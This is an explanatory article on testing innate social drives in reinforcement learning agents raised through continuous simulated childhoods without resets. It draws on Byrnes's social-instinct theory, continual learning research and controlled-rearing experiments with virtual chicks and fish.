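# Raising simulated social agents through a continuous childhood: continual learning without resets

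## What it means to raise one simulated agent without resets

A simulated childhood is a computer experiment in which a learning agent starts with a body, a few built-in motives and almost no knowledge, then lives through one long, unbroken stretch of experience among other agents. Many people who study social motivation suspect that attachment, sympathy or the wish for company rests on innate drives, meaning rewards or reactions that genes fix before an animal has any experience. Nobody can remove a drive from a human child to see what changes, but in a simulation the designer sets the innate drives and can add one, remove one or double its strength, then see what sort of individual the agent becomes.

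Simulated agents seldom grow up. Most practise a short scene, perhaps a million times, and the program resets everything after each attempt. A child has one continuous life, in which broken things stay broken and the people around the child remember, learn and age. It is far from obvious how much this difference matters for testing a drive.

### Reward, policy and the length of a day

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over time.

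Suppose an infant agent lives in a simulated house with one caregiver. The designer gives it a single innate drive, a reward of 1 at every step in which the caregiver is touching it and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random, so the infant flails and makes noises. Some noises happen to bring the caregiver and a reward follows, so the learning algorithm makes those noises more likely in similar situations. Months later the infant can crawl, and it has learned to go round the sofa and into the kitchen because the caregiver tends to be there at noon. The designer programmed only the reward for touch, and the infant learned from experience to seek the caregiver.

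How far ahead the infant looks depends on a number called the discount factor, written γ (gamma) and set between 0 and 1. The quantity that the agent learns to make large is the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still affect the agent's choices. For γ = 0.99, a common setting, that is 100 steps.

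Whether 100 steps is a long time depends on how much of the agent's life each step covers. Suppose the infant makes ten decisions a second and is awake for twelve hours a day. A day is then 432,000 steps and a year about 158 million. These are days and years of the agent's subjective time, not computing time. On this scale, γ = 0.99 gives the infant a horizon of ten seconds. A hug one minute away counts for about a quarter of one percent of a hug now, and a hug this afternoon counts for almost nothing. To extend the horizon to a full day, the designer would have to set γ to about 0.9999977.

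Animals face a version of the same difficulty, since the outcomes of survival and reproduction come far too late to teach a newborn anything. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine essay on the brain's reward signals, describes evolution's solution as a scaffold of intermediate rewards. Food, warmth, play and contact feel good immediately, and the skills they teach become useful years later. A social drive is one such reward, so judging it means looking at effects well beyond the agent's horizon.

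### What a reset takes away

An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends with a fresh start. In an episodic version of the nursery, the infant begins in the middle of the rug with the caregiver in the doorway, and the program returns both to those positions after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of subjective time. A year of experience comes to about 158,000 such scenes. Each return is a reset, which restores the world, the body or the agent to an earlier state and so erases the consequences of past actions. Ordinary training resets the world and the body but not the policy, so the infant's skill accumulates across scenes even though each reset erases its history.

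Designers like resets because they help an agent learn. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten desirable properties for agents that learn throughout one life, describes the benefits. The agent can sample the same situation repeatedly from controlled starting points. It can also use the end of an episode as a signal to consolidate what it has learned or to switch behaviour. And a reset lets the agent recover from any bad situation it has got into, by replenishing what it used up and undoing what it did to its surroundings.

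Each of these services also cuts a link between an earlier action and a later observation. For example, a simulated caregiver might tire of false alarms and come more slowly each time the infant cries for no reason. Over 100 seconds this tiredness hardly builds up before the reset erases it, so the infant gets the most touch by crying without pause. In an unbroken life, the same policy wears the caregiver out within a week. A researcher who saw only the episodes might conclude that a reward for touch produces constant crying, while one who watched the whole childhood might see the infant learn to cry only when it needs care. If the caregiver had no memory, the two experiments would come out alike. Hidden resets can also make a stable world look inconsistent to the agent, as Meinert and colleagues point out, such as when a resource it has exhausted reappears.

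Meinert and colleagues propose that a boundary between episodes matters only if the acting or learning system relies on its signal, or if the reset that comes with it restores an earlier state, allows repeated sampling or erases consequences. The word "episode" in a program's code is therefore not enough to show that a boundary matters. For example, a researcher can split one continuous year into 365 log files without resetting anything.

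### A drive is only half of the design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a model of the brain that makes simulation look like the natural way to test a drive. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and the striatum, holds learning algorithms that start from random settings and produces nothing useful at birth. The "Steering Subsystem", made up of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds genetically specified logic. It runs reflexes by itself and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In this model, squirrels and people have much the same learning machinery, and squirrels bury nuts because their Steering Subsystem rewards different things.

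This division makes social drives hard to explain. Genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in the learning part will come to represent "my mother", so it is unclear how they could attach a feeling to her. Byrnes's answer, as Asterisk recounts it, is that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Touch sets off an innate calming reaction in the infant. An assessor takes in whatever the infant has learned to perceive and keeps the connections that help it predict the calm. The predictors might be footsteps on the stairs, then a voice, and eventually perhaps the expectation that she will be back soon. Those learned patterns can then trigger some of the calm themselves.

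If that is roughly right, a proposed drive is a short piece of code, but reading it tells us little about the adult agent, because the drive acts through concepts the agent has yet to form. Someone has to run the learning to see how the adult turns out.

The model itself is open to dispute. Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, grants that his hypotheses about social instincts need much more work and more experimental data. A deeper disagreement is over whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, lists likely opponents of this idea, including most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and people who think of evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the newborn cortex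 some working abilities. If the opponents are right, a simulated infant with a random network lacks something that every human newborn has, and a drive that fails in the simulation might still work in a child.

Byrnes thinks that raising an artificial agent in a loving human family would not be enough to give it human values, because the agent also needs innate drives that respond to kindness. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and some of those attempts ended in mauling. In a cleaner example from machine learning, Byrnes says that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start pursuing justice. Likewise, a devoted caregiver will not instill human values in a simulated infant whose policy gets no reward from touch, faces or voices. Byrnes's recipe combines suitable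 innate social drives with suitable life experience, and a simulated childhood is an attempt to supply both.

Three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg made an early attempt at such a test. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"* (2022), describes a toy world, a simple reinforcement learning agent built on a first version of Byrnes's framework, and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. The group wanted to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, and to find out whether instincts shorten training. They then planned to test whether a few instincts are enough to produce prosocial behaviour in groups of agents. In the best case, the agents would act as though they valued altruism or honesty.

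Progress was slow. The group's first status report, *Aintelope project update* (2024), says that volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began funding two members for six months. It describes a savanna environment, agents with several instincts at once and a series of hackathons, but reports no findings about social drives. The organisation is still active as a German nonprofit, but its aims have shifted. The Foresight Institute's profile of the group's director, *Gunnar Zarncke*, lists his 2026 project as "Unsupervised Agent Discovery", a method for finding agents inside complex systems without assuming where they are. On Manifund, a funding platform, Zarncke describes the group's work as reverse-engineering the motivations of human and multi-agent systems. Aintelope has not settled its 2022 question about instincts, which is still a good one.

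### No labels, no resets, no end to learning

"Continual reinforcement learning" usually means learning from reward in a setting where the best agents never stop learning. This definition leaves the experimental conditions fairly open, so Meinert and colleagues add three requirements. The agent gets no task labels or notice that the task has changed, it lives one life without resets, and it keeps learning throughout. None of these requirements implies the other two.

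Suppose the mother looks after the infant in the morning and a nanny takes over after lunch. A label would be an extra input that reads 1 for the mother and 2 for the nanny, or a signal to the learning algorithm at the handover. The input indicates which habits the policy should use, and the signal indicates when the learning algorithm should store what it has learned. Without labels, the infant has to work out from faces and manners who is on duty. A designer who withholds every label can still return everyone to the rug every 100 seconds or switch off learning altogether. The mother can also still give the infant a goal by calling "come here", because her call is an ordinary event in its world.

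Removing resets does not by itself make an agent learn continually. An infant whose policy was fixed after earlier training could live in the house for a simulated year. The toys it broke would stay broken and the caregiver would grow tired of its crying, but none of its experiences would change how it behaved later. The environment could also still signal each change of caregiver, for example with a lamp on the wall.

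Ordinary training already meets the requirement of learning throughout, because the algorithm adjusts the policy after every few actions, even though the scene keeps restarting and a label identifies the caregiver. Meinert and colleagues define this requirement broadly. Learning may change only a memory or some other internal state, and not the network's weights, as long as new evidence can still influence later behaviour. A simulated infant with a fixed network might therefore meet the requirement by keeping a growing written record of its experiences.

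Published methods can also meet only some of these conditions. Meinert and colleagues discuss 3RL, a system by Caccia and colleagues that infers its current task from recent events and so acts without task labels. But it stores experience from the current task separately from earlier experience, so its training still uses the task boundaries, and its environments reset in the usual way. Anand and Precup met the full set of conditions on a small scale. They ran an agent called PT-DQN through one unbroken life in Jelly Bean World, a simple persistent environment, while the rewards changed on a schedule hidden from it. This environment is much simpler than a household with a nanny. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties on their list.

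They also mention that researchers often try many settings on complete lifetimes and keep the best, which gives the agent information that a creature with only one life could never have. The matter seems less clear-cut for innate drives, because evolution also tuned those over many whole lives.

 Tuning a drive in one household and then testing it in the same household has no such excuse.

### What else can fail in a long life

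Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by learning something new. For example, a simulated infant that spends a month with only the nanny may forget how to get its mother to come.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. A simulated infant with this problem still manages its old routines with its mother and nanny, but when a grandmother moves in, it never learns her habits, however long it spends with her.

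Either failure can be mistaken for a bad drive. If the infant ignores its grandmother, the reward for touch may have been too weak to carry over to new people, or the network may have stopped learning by the time she arrived. Meinert and colleagues recommend measuring performance throughout each transition and testing at later and later ages whether the agent can still learn something new. In the nursery, a researcher could give the infant an unrelated puzzle at the same age. If it fails at the puzzle too, its response to the grandmother is not evidence against the drive. Engineers have remedies for both failures, but a remedy that changes how the infant learns may also change what the drive does.

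The people in the house also learn, which makes the infant's problem even harder. Each is a non-stationary partner, meaning another agent whose behaviour changes over time. Meinert and colleagues note that such a partner may be changing in response to the learner itself. The mother, for example, comes more slowly after false alarms. These changes may also keep the infant learning. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) observes that reinforcement learning agents produce their own data by acting, and that in small, unchanging worlds they settle into repeating the same actions and learn nothing more. Other agents can disturb that routine, though groups of learning agents also tend to settle into a fixed pattern or a cycle.

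### Would the two tests agree?

A verdict on a drive is a judgement about whether it produces the behaviour its proposer predicted. The central question is whether testing a drive in short episodes would lead to the same verdict as testing it in a continuous childhood. This matters in practice because a laboratory can run thousands of 100-second scenes in parallel, but it has to run the 158 million steps of a single year one after another.

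Byrnes gives reasons both for skipping a simulated childhood and for including it. He suggests that, as a first approximation, an agent that never stops learning will end up with whatever habits suit its innate drives and present surroundings, much as grown children in a distant city drop the habits their parents taught them. If the effects of early experience fade like this, a researcher can skip the childhood and test the innate drives under adult conditions. But Byrnes considers the approximation too simple. People from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, severe early deprivation has lasting effects, and an agent may take irreversible steps before later experience can correct what it learned earlier.

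The agent's setting may also matter as much as the length of its life. Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, suspects that human social instincts may have the effects we want only if the agent runs at human speed, in a human society with some balance of power, for as long as it runs. If so, a drive could work throughout a complete simulated childhood and still fail once the agent leaves the group it grew up in.

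## Theory: which social drives need a continuous history

How much history a drive needs depends on how the drive works. In Byrnes's model, innate drives become attached to particular people through predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Evolution, or a designer, can let such a predictor learn for a few hours and then freeze it, let it learn for life, or switch its learning on and off from one second to the next. These choices affect how well a short scene can replace a childhood.

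### Imprinting, or a detector that stops learning

Newly hatched geese attach themselves to a conspicuous object, almost always their mother, and follow it around. A gosling without its mother will attach itself to another animal, a boot or a box instead. This happens in a critical period, a strictly limited stage of life in which an experience has an effect it would not have later. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) puts the period at 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

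Byrnes sketches a circuit that could do this. The gosling has one Thought Assessor dedicated to its mother, which takes its input mainly from vision. It also has a crude innate image processor in the midbrain that reacts to anything roughly mother-like. Whenever that processor fires during the critical period, the Steering Subsystem sends a correction that trains the assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. After the period ends, the Steering Subsystem always sends an error of zero, so the assessor never changes again. From then on, its score depends on how closely the current view resembles the object from the first day. The Steering Subsystem can reward the gosling when the score is high, which encourages it to stay near the object, look at it and plan to get back to it.

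A small calculation shows what the freezing does. Suppose each correction moves the detector's score a tenth of the way to its target:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (target − old score)

The score starts at 0 and the target is 1. The first update raises the score to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the twentieth to 1 − 0.9²⁰, which is 0.88. If the window closes at that point, the mother still scores 0.88 a year later. If the window stays open and the next fifty corrections have a target of 0, because the image processor does not react to a mother who is sitting still, the score falls to 0.88 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the attachment is lost.

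In a short test, it is hard to tell whether the learning window has closed or learning has only slowed. Suppose the detector keeps learning after its first twenty updates, but each update moves its score only a thousandth of the way to the target. Fifty updates towards 0 lower the score to 0.84, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a permanent attachment, but five thousand lower it to 0.006.

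Resets can also disrupt the timing of imprinting. The window opens at 13 hours, or 468,000 steps at ten decisions a second, but a scene in the simulated nursery lasts only 1,000 steps. If the program resets the agent's age along with its body, the agent never reaches the window. If the age counter keeps running, the three-hour window covers 108 scenes, and the agent imprints on whatever appears in them. If a designer gave the caregiver a new face in every scene to make the training more varied, the agent would become attached to a blurred average of 108 faces.

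Even a perfectly frozen detector may fail over a long life. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the rest of the brain keeps learning, so the pattern that represents the mother may change until the frozen connections no longer match it. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and doubted that there was a direct fix, because after the window no independent signal remains to identify the mother. A detector that retrained itself whenever its confidence reached 95 percent might keep track of her, or it might "go off the rails" and end up responding to noise. He also suggested that an adolescent goose might switch to another mechanism, such as a wish to be with familiar geese. In a later exchange under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he argued that adults can still understand memories from decades ago, so the brain's patterns must stay fairly stable after early childhood. An artificial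 network may not be as stable, so a simulated gosling might stop recognizing its mother for reasons unrelated to the drive.

Byrnes presents the circuit as an exercise in thinking about such mechanisms and admits that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. Experiments with virtual chicks are better evidence of whether a circuit like this works.

### Fear of strangers, or a reaction that every visit revises

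Many small children are happy to see an adult they know and scared of one they don't, especially if the stranger picks them up. In Byrnes's sketch of this reaction, innate detectors in the brainstem respond to the sight, sound and smell of an adult, and by default their signal triggers fear. But the circuit also receives predictions from the Thought Assessors, and a prediction of comfort or affection overrides the default.

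At the first meeting the assessors predict nothing in particular, so the child is scared, and the assessors learn from the fear. At the second meeting they predict fear, and the child is scared again, but this time the stranger stays for a while, plays and brings out a new toy. Nothing bad happens, the fear subsides, and the assessors learn to associate the stranger with play. At the third meeting they predict comfort, and the child relaxes.

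This drive has no critical period, but it does require that the same individual come back and that the child retain what it learned last time. Ordinary training can meet both requirements if the designer keeps the same cast from scene to scene, since it resets the room but not the learned network. Short scenes could still spoil the test. If the fear takes ten minutes to subside and every scene ends after 100 seconds, the assessors learn only from the frightening part, and each visit makes the fear worse. An experimenter would conclude that the drive produces a child who is afraid of everyone, when the same code might have produced a friendship if the scene had run for a whole afternoon.

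A predictor that never stops learning also gradually loses the effects of its early experience. In the calculation above, each update keeps nine tenths of the old score, so after fifty updates the starting score contributes only half a percent. Two children with opposite first impressions of a visitor will feel much the same about her after fifty identical visits. This fits Byrnes's (2023) broader argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that personality is mostly independent of how parents raise their children, leaving aside flagrant abuse and neglect. For drives that learn this way, a researcher may need to simulate only the recent past.

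With a frozen predictor, early events keep their full weight and their order matters. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) lists this path-dependence as one of the main difficulties with any scheme that stops updating an agent's desires early. To draw conclusions, a researcher therefore needs to run many childhoods with different early experiences, since a different first day might have produced a different adult. How strict such early learning periods are in real animals and children is a question for biologists.

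### Learning only when attention is in the right place

A predictor may also learn only at certain moments. Byrnes's current example, from the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is a predictor of physiological arousal, the alertness that comes with a racing heart. It learns only while the person attends to sensations from their own body. At those moments, the person's concept of being worked up is active when their body really is worked up, so the predictor can pick out that concept by its correlation with actual arousal.

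Now suppose the person reads a novel whose hero is in a rage. The concept of rage is active, but the reader's body is mildly angry at most. If the predictor kept learning, the correlations would "get messed up", as Byrnes puts it. So the Steering Subsystem sets the predictor's learning rate to zero while attention is on the book, though the predictor still produces an output.

Byrnes builds his account of sympathy on this arrangement. When someone sees or hears another person, an innate reflex briefly turns attention away from the observer's own body. Without their usual input, the observer's concepts of feelings shift to match the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active. The predictor responds as it would to the observer's own stress, and a gate that opens only during the reflex passes the result to the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic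 simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and is little more than an association between Zoe and stress, but it signals to the innate circuitry how Zoe seems to feel.

Anyone building this would be working from a design that is still changing. In May 2026, Byrnes withdrew the example for this part of the theory, a spider interrupting a daydream about Taylor Swift, as poorly and somewhat incorrectly described.

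### Would further learning erase sympathy?

During an empathetic simulation, the predictor is technically wrong because it signals stress when the observer's own body is calm. A learning algorithm that ran all the time would treat this signal as an error and gradually remove it.

The earlier rule that learning stops when attention leaves the body protects against this danger, though Byrnes's section on empathetic simulations does not state the danger explicitly. In a comment under the post, he explains that the predictor "won't disconnect" the concept of pleasure from the innate signal, because the learning rate is zero while attention is away from the body. Until the May 2026 revision, the section had a footnote referring readers to another post on what goes wrong if learning is always on.

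That post, *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024), states the claim most plainly. A baby who likes hugs may at first feel good when someone else gets one, because the two situations are similar. But the other person's hug brings the baby no touch, so the predicted reward doesn't arrive and the baby's brain learns to tell the two situations apart. Byrnes thinks this kind of spillover "doesn't even last five minutes" unless a specific evolved mechanism blocks the correction.

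Byrnes was answering Beren Millidge (2023), who argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy can start without a special circuit. According to Millidge, a brain that represents the world efficiently will store "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, so whatever value it learns for one will carry over to the other. Byrnes replied that tofu and feta are also similar, yet no adult likes feta merely because they like tofu. A commenter suggested a position in between: where the young cannot look after themselves, the good mood of others does predict food and comfort, so carrying the value over may not be a mistake that needs correcting. Byrnes objected that such a habit would fade like others from childhood, and that adolescents are notorious for not caring how their parents feel even while they still depend on them.

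A simulated life could help distinguish these views. Suppose the sight of another child in pain initially produces 0.3 of the infant's reaction to its own pain, and each sighting during which the infant feels no pain itself reduces that figure by a tenth. After twenty such sightings, it is down to 0.04. If Byrnes is right, an infant without a block on learning should show sympathy in its first few encounters and lose it soon afterwards, while an infant with the block should keep it. If the commenter is right, even the infant without the block should stay sympathetic for as long as it depends on others, and perhaps longer if kindness continues to benefit it. Testing whether sympathy outlasts dependence would require a simulated childhood that continues until the infant becomes independent.

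It is unclear how long the simpler test would have to run. A footnote in the March 2025 version of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* counts against the "five minutes", because Byrnes worried there that error signals would "gradually train away" the reaction to another person's pain. In a simulation, the number of corrections matters more than the time elapsed, since twenty sightings might take an afternoon in a crowded nursery or a year in a quiet house.

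### Ten seconds of foresight

An agent's learning rates determine how long past experience affects it, and its discount factor γ determines how much weight it gives to future rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, rewards in the first ten seconds get 63 percent of the total weight, and rewards in the first 30 seconds get 95 percent.

If the infant gives up 1 unit of reward to do a favour, a favour returned half a minute later must bring it 20 units to make up for the loss. The required return rises to about 400 units after a minute, and to a number with nearly 1,900 digits after one waking day.

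Removing the resets will not make such an agent look after its reputation. At the start of a 1,000-step scene, rewards that come after the scene make up only about 0.004 percent of the total weight, so the infant has practically the same incentives whether the world ends after 100 seconds or goes on for a year. Even a very short-sighted infant can learn that crying brings less touch within the next ten seconds once a caregiver has grown tired of false alarms. But it cannot learn to hold back false alarms today so that the caregiver will be more willing to respond next week.

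The designer can raise γ, but that makes it harder to tell which of many actions led to a distant reward. Alternatively, the infant can decide only once a minute, so that 100 steps last 100 minutes, but its behaviour will be much clumsier.

The drive itself can also give a reward early. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how people get rewards merely by thinking, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment and feels good now. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), a collection of Byrnes's working concepts, adds that imagining a friend's approval gives a faint version of the reward for actually receiving it. An infant with such a drive could share a toy because picturing its grandmother being pleased tomorrow is already rewarding. The ten-second horizon would then matter much less, but the infant would need to know its grandmother well enough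 to picture her reaction, which takes time.

### What a reset deletes between people

A debt exists because people remember a favour, and a reset that clears their memories cancels it. A grudge exists mainly in the injured party's memory. If the infant bites the nanny and finds her as friendly as ever in the next scene, it learns that biting has no consequences. Trust builds over many occasions when somebody could have let the infant down and did not, and a 100-second scene has room for only one or two of them. Reputation requires at least three people. For example, the grandmother may see the infant bite the nanny and become more careful around it, although it has never done anything to her. Irreversible harm does not depend on anyone's memory. If the infant leaves a toy on the stairs and the grandmother trips on it and breaks her hip, she stays injured even if everybody forgets why, unless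 a reset heals her.

In Byrnes's account, some of this history acts directly on the drive. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a compassion circuit with an innate variable that runs from enemy (negative) to friend (positive). When the variable is positive, another person's apparent pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad. When it is negative, these effects are reversed, which produces spite. Byrnes mostly leaves open how the variable is calculated, but he suggests that good experiences with a person, such as getting food from them when hungry, push it towards friend. The circuit also responds more strongly to people who seem important, such as a boss. He cites Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats release a trapped rat only when they feel friendly towards it.

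If an experimenter tests this circuit in 100-second scenes, each with a newly generated stranger, the variable has no time to move far from neutral, and the infant hardly reacts to the stranger's distress. The experimenter then rules out compassion even though the circuit worked as designed.

The selection of scenes can also change what an agent learns from the circuit. Byrnes argues that the circuit is especially active when another person looks at you or speaks to you, and that this person is then probably thinking about you. People whose circuit fires mostly at those times come to want to be liked. Others also react strongly to someone seen across the room or overheard in the distance, and they come to want people to be well. If every scene in the nursery opens with the caregiver in the doorway, looking at the infant, a year of these scenes might produce a craving for approval, even though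 the designer labelled the code "compassion". In an ordinary household, the infant would also see its mother on the phone or comforting someone else.

### Could saved states replace the past?

An agent may still not have to live its life in one continuous run. A computer can save the complete state of a simulation, with the weights of every network, the memories of every agent and the position of every toy. If the file contains everything that influences what happens next, including debts and grudges, a scene started from it will unfold as the continuing lifetime would have, apart from chance. A drive would then need only the state that a history leaves behind, not the continuous history itself. A laboratory could run one childhood, save it every week and start thousands of short scenes from each file.

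A simulation can use fewer resources by saving less of its state between scenes. The program can put the toys back on the shelf after each scene while the infant and the caregiver keep their memories. The designer can also invent a past, for example by starting the scene with the counter at six if the caregiver's program counts false alarms.

This argument is right in principle but hard to apply to partners who learn. A grudge in a trained network is spread over weights that nobody knows how to read, so a designer can't create one by setting a counter. The obstacle is the same one that arises when genes have to attach a feeling to a particular mother without containing a description of her. The practical way to give a simulated nanny a grudge is to let the infant bite her a few times, which means simulating the history after all. The infant's memory has to match hers, or it will have no way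 to understand her anger.

Saved states can also mislead when the drive under test has shaped the agent's past. Suppose a researcher saves a simulated two-year-old that grew up with a reward for touch, then removes the reward and runs a thousand scenes. Those scenes show how a two-year-old reacts to losing the drive. An infant that never had it would have sought less contact from the beginning, and its caregiver might have become more distant in response. To compare growing up with and without the drive, the researcher has to separate the two runs before the drive first has an effect, which for a reward for touch means at birth.

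Replays cause a different problem if the infant learns from them. It could try a thousand lies on the same trusting grandmother, with her trust restored each time, and become a far better liar than any child could. The researcher can prevent this by using replays only for measurement and discarding whatever the infant learns in them.

### Sorting the drives

A saved or invented state can sometimes substitute for a continuous history. The table applies Byrnes's sketches and the arithmetic above to a few candidate drives to assess how much history each one needs.

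| Drive | What the reaction depends on | Shortest fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Turning towards a face or voice | A present cue | One scene with any partner |
| Reward for touch | A present cue | One scene for the reaction itself, longer for the habits it produces |
| Imprinting | An individual remembered from an early window | One unbroken run through the window, then tests at later ages |
| Fear of strangers | An individual remembered from earlier visits | Several visits by the same person, each long enough for the fear to subside |
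| Compassion and spite | A relationship that has made the other a friend or an enemy | Scenes with partners who share a real or saved past with the agent |
| Wish to be liked | A relationship with people who matter to the agent and remember what it did | A long run, or saved states from one, in a group with memory |

Loneliness does not fit neatly into any of these rows. Byrnes believes that it has its own brain circuit. If it builds up with time spent alone, as hunger does with time since a meal, it requires only some hours without company, not a particular person or a relationship. An infant does not get lonely in 100 seconds, but this history is probably the easiest to invent, because the designer can start the scene with a single number set to "six hours alone".

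The same drive can also belong in different rows depending on what its proposer predicts. A reward for touch needs only a touch to fire, and a single scene will show whether the infant seeks it. If the proposer instead predicts that the infant will learn to cry only when it needs care, the test requires a household with a caregiver who remembers false alarms.

Byrnes is least confident about the parts of his theory that require the longest history. He regards the innate detectors for faces and voices as settled and feels "pretty good" about the use of attention and learning rates, but he calls his circuits for compassion and the wish to be liked speculative and "oversimplified at best". Short scenes therefore suit the parts least in doubt, while the speculative parts need partners with a history.

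## Controlled-rearing experiments with virtual chicks and fish

Controlled rearing means raising a newborn animal in surroundings that the experimenter controls in every detail, so that everything the animal has ever seen is known. Chicks and zebrafish suit the method because they can move about on their first day out of the egg. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has raised artificial animals in the same way, inside a video game engine. Each agent starts with a random network and grows up among others or beside a single object. It is rewarded only for curiosity, which means encountering things that its own model of the world predicts badly. It gets no reward for company.

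These agents have no imprinting circuit like the one Byrnes sketched, but many of them end up behaving as if they did, staying close to whatever they grew up with. However, the experimenters switch off the agents' learning before nearly every test, which would not happen in a continuing lifetime.

### Ten virtual chicks in a white room

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put ten agents with yellow, bird-like bodies into a bare white room. Each agent saw the room through a camera on its head, and at every step it could move forwards or backwards, turn or stay still.

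An agent's brain had two parts. Its world model reduced the current image to a short list of numbers, took account of the action the agent had chosen and predicted the list for the next image. When the next image arrived, the program measured how wrong the prediction was. The other part was the policy, which learned to choose actions that led to large errors:

reward = 0.1 × prediction error − cost of movement

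The penalty was 0.001 for a step forwards, 0.01 for a step backwards and zero for staying still. Lee and colleagues expected curiosity alone to draw the agents together, because each agent would soon learn to predict the white walls but not the movements of the nine other agents.

Training lasted for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. At the start of each episode, the program placed the ten agents at random positions, facing in random directions. The agents kept their networks between episodes, so each had a single learning history of a million steps, or about 28 hours at the simulated nursery's pace of ten steps a second. The learning rate, which determines how much each update changes a network, fell linearly from 0.001 to 0 by the end of training. Lee and colleagues then froze the networks, stopped the rewards and watched the agents for another 50 episodes of 2,000 steps.

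They measured grouping with the nearest neighbour index, or NNI:

NNI = average distance to the nearest neighbour ÷ average distance expected by chance

An index of 1 means the agents are scattered at random. It approaches 0 as they cluster and rises above 1 as they spread out. The nearest-neighbour distance expected by chance is half the square root of the floor area per agent, so for ten agents in a room 60 units square it is about 9.5 units. The trained agents had an average index of 0.22, which puts the nearest neighbour about two units away, roughly the width of a body. Untrained agents that chose their actions at random had an index of about 0.85. The trained agents also grouped when Lee and colleagues changed the angle and brightness of the light, which altered how the agents looked to one another.

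In a more natural scene, a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, Lee and colleagues raised ten agents together and ten alone. When tested as a group, the agents raised together had an index of 0.40, while those raised alone had an index of 1.19 and largely ignored one another. The same reward therefore produced grouping only in the agents raised together.

Lee and colleagues also varied the strength of the curiosity reward. With a multiplier of 0.1 or 1 the agents grouped, but with 0.01 they were no closer together than random agents. Lee and colleagues conclude that curiosity plays a key part in grouping. However, the penalty for moving stayed the same while the curiosity reward shrank, so at the lowest setting the reward may no longer have outweighed the penalty. That could also explain the result, because agents that stay where the program put them have an index of about 1, as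 random agents do.

The last experiment copied the standard test of imprinting. An agent grew up alone in a smaller room with one object, which moved around and switched to a new random movement every ten steps. Lee and colleagues then gave the agent a choice between that object and one with a different colour or shape. For every object tested, agents spent more than half their time with the familiar one, though they had never seen another object during training.

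The resets may have contributed to the grouping. The program scattered the agents 1,000 times, which gave them 1,000 chances to find one another from across the room. In one unbroken run, ten agents might find one another early, stay huddled and get little practice at approaching from a distance. If an experimenter then scattered them for a test, they might group poorly. Lee and colleagues did not try an unbroken run, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the resets.

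### Twenty checkpoints for twenty days

Simulated animals can be compared with real ones only if both have the same upbringing and take the same tests. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) built "digital twins", virtual copies of tanks in which biologists had raised real zebrafish.

The first study they copied was by Hinz and de Polavieja (2017), who followed young zebrafish day by day. The fish began turning towards each other about 7 days after fertilisation and did so more and more until they were three weeks old. Hinz and de Polavieja could describe most of this change with a single number, the attraction parameter p. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, then

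P(turning towards the N₁ side) = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

Here p is the share of time that the fish spends interacting. During that time it heads for a companion chosen at random, and otherwise it is equally likely to turn either way. In the real fish, p rose from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. With a single companion nearby, a 6-day-old would therefore turn towards it 50.5 percent of the time, barely above chance, and an adult 77 percent.

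McGraw and colleagues raised twenty artificial fish together in a virtual tank for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, placing them at new random positions for each episode. They saved every fish's network at twenty equally spaced points and matched these checkpoints to the twenty days of data from the real fish. To measure distances, they put pairs of fish from the same checkpoint into a test arena with learning off. To measure turning, they showed each saved network 600 still images of each arrangement of neighbours and counted the left and right turns.

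McGraw and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of curiosity reward, all based on prediction error. With each one, the fish swam closer together as training went on, and p rose to the adult value or higher. This is fairly impressive, because the researchers did not fit the artificial fish to data from real ones.

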